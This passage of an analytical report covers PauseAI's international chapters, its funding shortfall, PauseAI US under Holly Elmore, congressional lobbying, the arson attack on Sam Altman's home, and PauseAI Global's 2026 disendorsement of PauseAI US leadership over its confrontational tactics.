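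3. After the event the group joins a monthly call with the other local groups, and the national chapter begins to track its results.
4. The national chapter offers topics and actions for meetings. Groups often try their own ideas instead, and other cities can copy the ones that work.
5. If the leader leaves, the national chapter keeps the group going.

The last step guards against relying on one or two people, which had ended some early groups. Research also supports the personal visit. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who had applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. Nearly all of them believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends among the participants and earlier organising experience.

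By November the chapter had 15 local groups. If all 90 people at the Brandenburg Gate had come from them, each group would have sent six on average. The method seems good at creating and sustaining groups, but it depends on someone being able to volunteer full-time, and the groups are still small.

### Australia and Czechia

Michael Huang and Peter Horniak lead the Australian chapter. Australia was among the first non-European countries where PauseAI called a protest, outside a talk by Sam Altman in Melbourne in June 2023, and it took part in the international protests of May 2024. The chapter has its own campaigns page. Da Rui and Fournes name it among the chapters that kept growing after the London PauseCon of June 2025, but they describe no Australian campaign, government submission or meeting with a minister, perhaps because they chose their examples from Europe. The record is too thin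 to judge what Huang and Horniak have achieved.

Matěj Jaroš leads the Czech chapter. People who had trained in Brussels in February returned to Czechia and organised what PauseAI calls the largest AI safety events in the country that year. Ondřej Kolář, a Czech MEP, hosted PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament. Chapters in Romania and Spain were still on their first or second substantial project at that point.

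PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, although it says it is building contacts there. This is a serious gap for a campaign that wants a treaty that binds China. Da Rui and Fournes hope that visible groups in several Asian countries would weaken the argument that the other side will never stop. They don't explain how a protest movement could work inside China, where the authorities restrict independent campaigning.

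### Brussels and the joint campaigns

PauseCon Brussels, the successor to the London conference of June 2025, brought together about eighty people from fifteen countries in February 2026. It led to the Czech events and the new Belgian chapter, and prompted some volunteer lawyers to explore whether they could sue governments for negligence over AI risk. The German chapter gained another full-time organiser. On 23 February PauseAI demonstrated outside the European Parliament to ask the EU to open talks on a global treaty.

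PauseAI held its conference inside the building. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the main speech, and the panellists came from four political families. Eight of the 720 MEPs attended. Brando Benifei, who had steered the EU's AI Act through the Parliament with a colleague, suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI to include conditional restrictions on development once a model passes certain capability thresholds. The code is a voluntary document that helps developers show they are complying with the Act.

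That is closer to a pause than anything else the chapters have obtained from a senior legislator in Brussels. PauseAI says the conference led him to suggest it, but he had worked on AI law for years and may have had the idea already. As a parliamentarian, he could not change the code alone, and Da Rui and Fournes do not report that anybody pursued it.

The campaign around the India summit that month was the first that PauseAI coordinated across its chapters, and twelve of them took part. Supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries and added thousands of signatures to a petition. If they sent 5,000 emails, the average would be about 360 per country, enough for a few politicians to notice if the emails went to the same offices, but too few if they were spread over a whole parliament. Da Rui and Fournes call the campaign a successful test of their infrastructure.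 That modest description is fair, because they report no government that changed its position at the summit or afterwards.

PauseAI Global also gave the chapters Activoice, a tool that lets supporters send their representatives a personalised email in under a minute. Each chapter chooses its own targets. Before Activoice, PauseAI could not tell how many people took part in a campaign.

Activoice fits awkwardly with the theory behind it. Da Rui and Fournes argue that letters impress politicians because voters have taken the time to find out whom to write to and think about what to say. Activoice removes most of that effort, so its emails are better evidence of how many people support the cause than of how committed they are. Da Rui and Fournes expect experienced volunteers who meet politicians in person to make the more persuasive part of the case. PauseAI would learn more about whether the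 emails work if it published how many politicians replied, and how many then asked a question, signed a letter or tabled an amendment.

### Money

When Da Rui and Fournes published their appeal in June 2026, PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and was due to run out of money in October. According to Fournes, the Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024 alone. The appeal set out three levels of funding.

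| Budget per year | What PauseAI Global would do |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | Keep the executive team and hold two PauseCons a year, without making them bigger |
| About $1 million | Hire directors for operations, policy and fundraising and two regional organisers; give new chapters start-up money; expand in Asia |
| About $3.5 million | Employ five regional organisers, a content team and senior lobbyists in places such as Britain and the EU; pay for advertising campaigns; raise chapter funding about tenfold |

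Even the lowest figure exceeds PauseAI's past average of under $200,000 a year, largely because it now has an executive team to pay. Fournes was over 80% confident that ten times the resources would let PauseAI build a large and effective movement in under two years. The chapters' record only partly supports this. Da Rui and Fournes say that the chapters delivered most of the visible successes of early 2026 and had planned them before the new central team took over. They credit the centre with staffing, funding and connecting the chapters, but accept that nobody can yet tell how much its new systems add. The French chapter, their best example, grew up around a founder who worked unpaid. Funding could allow more people to do what he did, but PauseAI might not find them.

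A reader asked how PauseAI was explaining the October deadline to volunteers, who might be putting months of work into an organisation about to lose its central team. Fournes replied that PauseAI was open about it but did not want to alarm people unnecessarily. He had just heard of a large donation that should keep PauseAI going for two more months, until about December. If the money ran out, volunteers would run PauseAI again.

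It is unclear whether PauseAI Global has found more money since then. The November rallies in Berlin and London are little evidence either way, because chapters can raise their own funds and could have held the rallies without PauseAI Global's help. The shortage came at a bad time. In September, Fournes believed that PauseAI's chance had arrived, and he told would-be volunteers that the existing organisations had too few people to do the work.

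## Holly Elmore, PauseAI US and the break with PauseAI Global, 2023 to 2026

PauseAI US was raising its own money well before PauseAI Global asked the other chapters to do so. Its founder, Holly Elmore, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, where she also organised effective altruists from 2014 to 2020. She then studied wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a think tank. In *Holly Elmore*, a short profile by the Future of Life Institute, she recalls that after the institute's open letter of March 2023 she saw a way to help that nobody was trying. She lost her job at Rethink Priorities because she pursued it.

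Within months Elmore had organised two protests, one against Meta for releasing its language models openly and one ahead of the British AI summit, according to The Inside View's interview *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. She had volunteers but handled the press alone, and she made an error in describing one of the protests. A critic wanted effective altruists to find ways to prevent such "unilateral action". Elmore replied in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* that she had made a mistake, felt terrible about it and had tried hard to correct it. She resolved to have her first employee check everything she published.

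### A staff of three

PauseAI US is a non-profit with 501(c)(3) status, which makes donations tax-deductible but limits spending on lobbying. In a November fundraising appeal, PauseAI US (2024) mentioned heavy start-up costs that year, so it probably became a legal entity in 2024 or shortly before. It had three staff at the time: Elmore, the operations director Lee Green, and Felix De Simone, who organises volunteers and lobbies in Washington. De Simone had worked on successful campaigns for a clean energy law in Massachusetts and a law protecting pollinators in California.

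The appeal came after the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave PauseAI US nothing in its main 2024 round. SFF had previously made the group several early grants. PauseAI US had enough money to last until the end of the year and needed $150,000 to reach the middle of 2025. A single donor sent $90,000, the value of one bitcoin.

In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a post addressed to effective altruists, Elmore projected a 2026 budget of $440,000 for PauseAI US and said she hoped to raise $1 million. The projected budget was roughly three quarters of what PauseAI Global had spent in its first three years, and PauseAI Global could not discipline PauseAI US by withholding money.

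Volunteers run PauseAI US's local groups, and the organisation asks group leaders for five to ten hours a week. *Local Group Leader*, a recruitment notice, says the organisation is in 20 American cities. By April 2026 it had about 30 groups and was aiming for about 75 by the end of the year. PauseAI US welcomes anyone who wants a pause, whatever the reason. Its members have included artists worried about copyright, climate activists and people from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

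### Lobbying Congress

By November 2024 De Simone had spoken to 16 congressional offices from both parties. Many had never heard that developers might lose control of an AI system. He told them to think of superintelligence as a doomsday device, whoever built it, rather than a weapon for the first country to build it. PauseAI US was also working with Gabriel Weil, a law professor, on a ballot initiative to make AI developers strictly liable for harm, similar to the liability bill that Miller campaigns for in Britain.

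In May 2025 the organisation joined the opposition to federal preemption, a plan to bar American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Republicans had put the plan into a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. PauseAI US (2025) asked supporters to urge their senators to invoke the Byrd Rule, which keeps matters unrelated to the budget out of such bills. Its page on a donation site, *PauseAI US*, reports 500 calls against preemption.

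In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan, using an amendment rather than the Byrd Rule, and PauseAI reported the result to its readers. Governors and attorneys general from both parties had also opposed preemption. The calls may have added to the pressure, but the margin was so wide that the plan would have failed without them.

PauseAI US, not PauseAI Global, ran the April 2026 PauseCon in Washington. A participant from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk of extinction from AI, described it in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*. De Simone arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least sixty people. A workshop prepared them to ask each office to support a treaty halting frontier AI and speak publicly about extinction. A more moderate option was to ask for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Republican senator Josh Hawley and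 Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal that would require federal testing of advanced systems.

Volunteers also learned to answer the objection that China would never stop. China has said publicly that it doesn't want to lose control of AI, and bitter enemies reached agreements during the Cold War. Governments could verify a halt because the supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies. Connor Leahy, a guest speaker, advised saying "multilateral agreement" instead of "treaty", since a treaty needs Senate ratification. The participant thought this advice was for a think tank expert, and that "treaty" was short enough to fit on a sign.

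The participant found the staffers interested but hard to read, because being friendly to constituents is part of their job. Representative Veronica Escobar of Texas had planned to attend one meeting but had time only to say hello. Other volunteers got a lead on at least two more offices. The participant reported no promise from any member of Congress, and the Evaluation Act had been stuck in a Senate committee for some time. The participant visited only Democrats' offices, and Democrats had little influence over Republican-controlled committees.

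On the Monday the volunteers protested in front of the Capitol. The protest attracted little outside attention, but the participant, who had never been to one before, left more willing to attend another. Training sixty people to lobby may matter more to a young organisation than anything they achieved on their first visit, provided they follow up.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Elmore was on her way to Washington when someone attacked Altman's San Francisco home with an incendiary weapon on 10 April. Police arrested a 20-year-old man. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the man had posted on PauseAI's Discord server, where he wrote in one December 2025 message that it was "time to actually act".

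PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and described the suspect's connection to the organisation. He had joined its public server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. He held no role in PauseAI and attended none of its events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, which is routine after a ban, until colleagues realised that investigators might need them. Most of these details come from PauseAI, which had an obvious interest in showing that the connection was weak, though admitting the deletions did not help its case.

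Elmore told Goldman that the group's rule against violence had always been clear. She said the server was global and separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise, and that the suspect had never got any further towards joining. She had also expelled two activists because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience, and they then founded Stop AI. In November 2025 callers told police that one of the two had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year.

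Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of such groups, accepted that Elmore had never advocated violence but argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can still radicalise young and anxious followers. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. PauseAI's theory was that frightened people look for something to do, and a peaceful movement gives them an alternative to acting alone.

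A single case can't decide between these views. If the suspect carried out the attack, his two years on a peaceful movement's server did not stop him. But he never took part in the movement's campaigns, so his case is little evidence of whether they would have helped him. Other campaigners quickly rejected violence on practical grounds too. *You can't trust violence*, an essay by an advocate of reducing AI risk, predicts that terrorism would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent.

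### Elmore's case for public condemnation

At PauseCon, Elmore spoke in favour of "moralizing, confrontational advocacy". A participant noticed the contrast with the lobbying workshop, which taught people to be polite. Both approaches were part of the same strategy, in which volunteers were courteous to the politicians they wanted to persuade, while Elmore condemned people at AI companies and their defenders.

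Elmore reasons that if frontier AI may kill everyone, then helping to build it is seriously wrong, and so is lending its builders respectability. In a 2026 post on X she wrote, "It's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them." She said the same of having friends with a stake in the industry. She also said there was no right way to deliver the criticism, because people who are doing wrong do not want to hear it.

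Many people concerned about AI safety take jobs at AI companies in the hope of making them more careful. Elmore thinks this rarely works, because such employees underestimate how hard it is to resist the views of those around them and end up finding reasons for one another to stay. She expects useful technical safety work only after a pause, with a regulator outside the industry. She compares relying on the companies' voluntary commitments to relying on slaveholders to end slavery.

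She also thinks confrontation gets results, because polite criticism is easy to ignore, whereas an angry exchange may be the first step towards a change of mind. She has found that calling people out brings in donations and volunteers. She doesn't expect to win over effective altruists by argument, but thinks they will support a pause once it is popular.

The replies to her post to effective altruists give some evidence on both sides. One reader wrote that her tone attracts people who are disillusioned with the movement but still think the way it taught them to. Another warned that she was driving away undecided people, and she accused him of threatening to stop caring about the problem. She had mistaken a supporter for an opponent. A third reader pointed out that he had worked with De Simone on a project in favour of grassroots lobbying of Congress.

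In the same post she claimed that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had lied to her in 2023 about why it would not support advocacy for a pause, because it served Anthropic's interests. She gave no evidence in the post for this motive. Such accusations are harder to defend than her general argument, which depends on what people do rather than what they secretly intend.

### The disendorsement

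PauseAI Global had already tried to distance itself from PauseAI US. When da Rui and Fournes published their June 2026 appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, they added a note that it did not concern PauseAI US, a separate organization with different leadership and a different approach. A commenter replied that the public doesn't see the two groups as separate, and that what one does reflects on the other.

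PauseAI Global broke openly with Elmore around early September, when Fournes announced in an email to supporters that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". This referred to Elmore and those who run the organisation with her. Fournes told American supporters that he looked forward to building more with them.

The main reason Fournes gave was PauseAI Global's rule on criticism, under which the organization approves of pointing out harmful actions but condemns attacks on people's character. It considers such attacks incompatible with nonviolence, both in principle and in their effects. His tactical reason was that he believed people working on AI safety were beginning to change their minds and would back a pause if campaigners made it easy for them. He thought a movement that relied on shaming and personal drama would keep them away.

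The email did not settle who could use the name. PauseAI Global's charter, adopted in March, allows it to revoke a chapter's brand licence, but PauseAI US was a separate legal entity with its own staff and donors. In the debate that followed, someone suggested that a funder might pay Elmore to hand over the name and start again under a more polemical one. Supporters now had to check which PauseAI they were joining or donating to, and one volunteer who received the email called the situation really confusing for newcomers.

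### Whether character is a fair target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought PauseAI Global had good reason to leave, though he did not endorse all of its reasoning. He said that in its position he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change his own organisation's name to do it. A British supporter described hesitating to join PauseAI UK because the whole movement had seemed to approve of Elmore's approach. A man who works on AI safety complained that Elmore had compared him to a defender of slavery over a post about a conference. He said the post was a joke, but one of her defenders had also taken it seriously.

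Many people who disliked Elmore's conduct still rejected the rule. They argued that people judge character mainly by actions, and that a movement that cannot call anyone untrustworthy cannot warn its members about a company head who breaks promises. Several found it absurd to treat criticism of character as a kind of violence. PauseAI Global's tactical reason is the stronger of the two because it depends only on the claim that insults put off potential allies, which the British supporter's story illustrates.

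Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, defended much of what Elmore does, but criticised her for sometimes judging people on impressions she doesn't explain. He argued that if building superintelligence soon would kill everyone, it follows that the people building it should be condemned. Another commenter objected that someone who does harm unknowingly is not necessarily a bad person, but added that deceiving oneself about the danger is also wrong, which leaves fewer people at AI companies with an excuse.

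One participant proposed that organisations report what they can verify, such as a company abandoning a commitment, and leave judgments of character to individuals. A PauseAI group can verify whether a company broke a promise, but not what all its members think of Sam Altman. The rule would be workable for most chapters but hard to apply to PauseAI US because, as another participant noted, Elmore maintains that her personal attacks represent the organisation's views.

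The sharpest disagreement was over punishment. Elmore had written a blog post imagining a disaster that finally leads to a pause, in which she called for something like the Nuremberg trials for those responsible. Critics saw this as a call for state violence, even against safety researchers. They also thought it unwise, because researchers who expect to stand trial after a pause have little reason to help bring one about, for instance by writing a paper that campaigners could show to politicians.

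Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that societies hold trials so that people do not take revenge themselves. He wanted prosecutors to use existing laws, such as those against reckless endangerment, and said he would accept whatever the courts decided. His argument is a good defence of ordinary prosecutions, but Elmore's proposal went further. She raised the objection that building superintelligence had broken no law and dismissed it, saying the Nuremberg defendants had argued the same.

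Since 2024, PauseAI US has defended its bluntness by citing the radical flank effect, in which a group with extreme demands makes more moderate groups look reasonable. Sceptics doubted that harsh moral condemnation had worked for animal advocates. Even if the effect is real, it works only if the public can tell the radicals from the moderates, which is difficult when both are called PauseAI. People who value Elmore's role therefore have their own reason to want separate names.

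One commenter suspected that the decision was about money. According to the commenter, the SFF had refused to fund PauseAI because it excluded all advocacy and anything resembling a call for violence, even a joke told through a fictional character. The commenter thought this refusal had made PauseAI Global afraid of offending large funders and their allies, whom PauseAI US had angered. PauseAI Global was short of money in September, but the commenter was guessing at its motives. If the fund excluded all advocacy, dropping Elmore would not have made PauseAI Global eligible. Other donors may have mattered more. Goldman names the Future of Life Institute as PauseAI's largest single funder.

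Another participant expected the break to end PauseAI US by scaring off its donors. Elmore had written before the break that PauseAI US had many funders, which would make losing any one of them less damaging. On 25 November, Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, described grassroots groups in general as very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety, and wanted new money to reach them within weeks.
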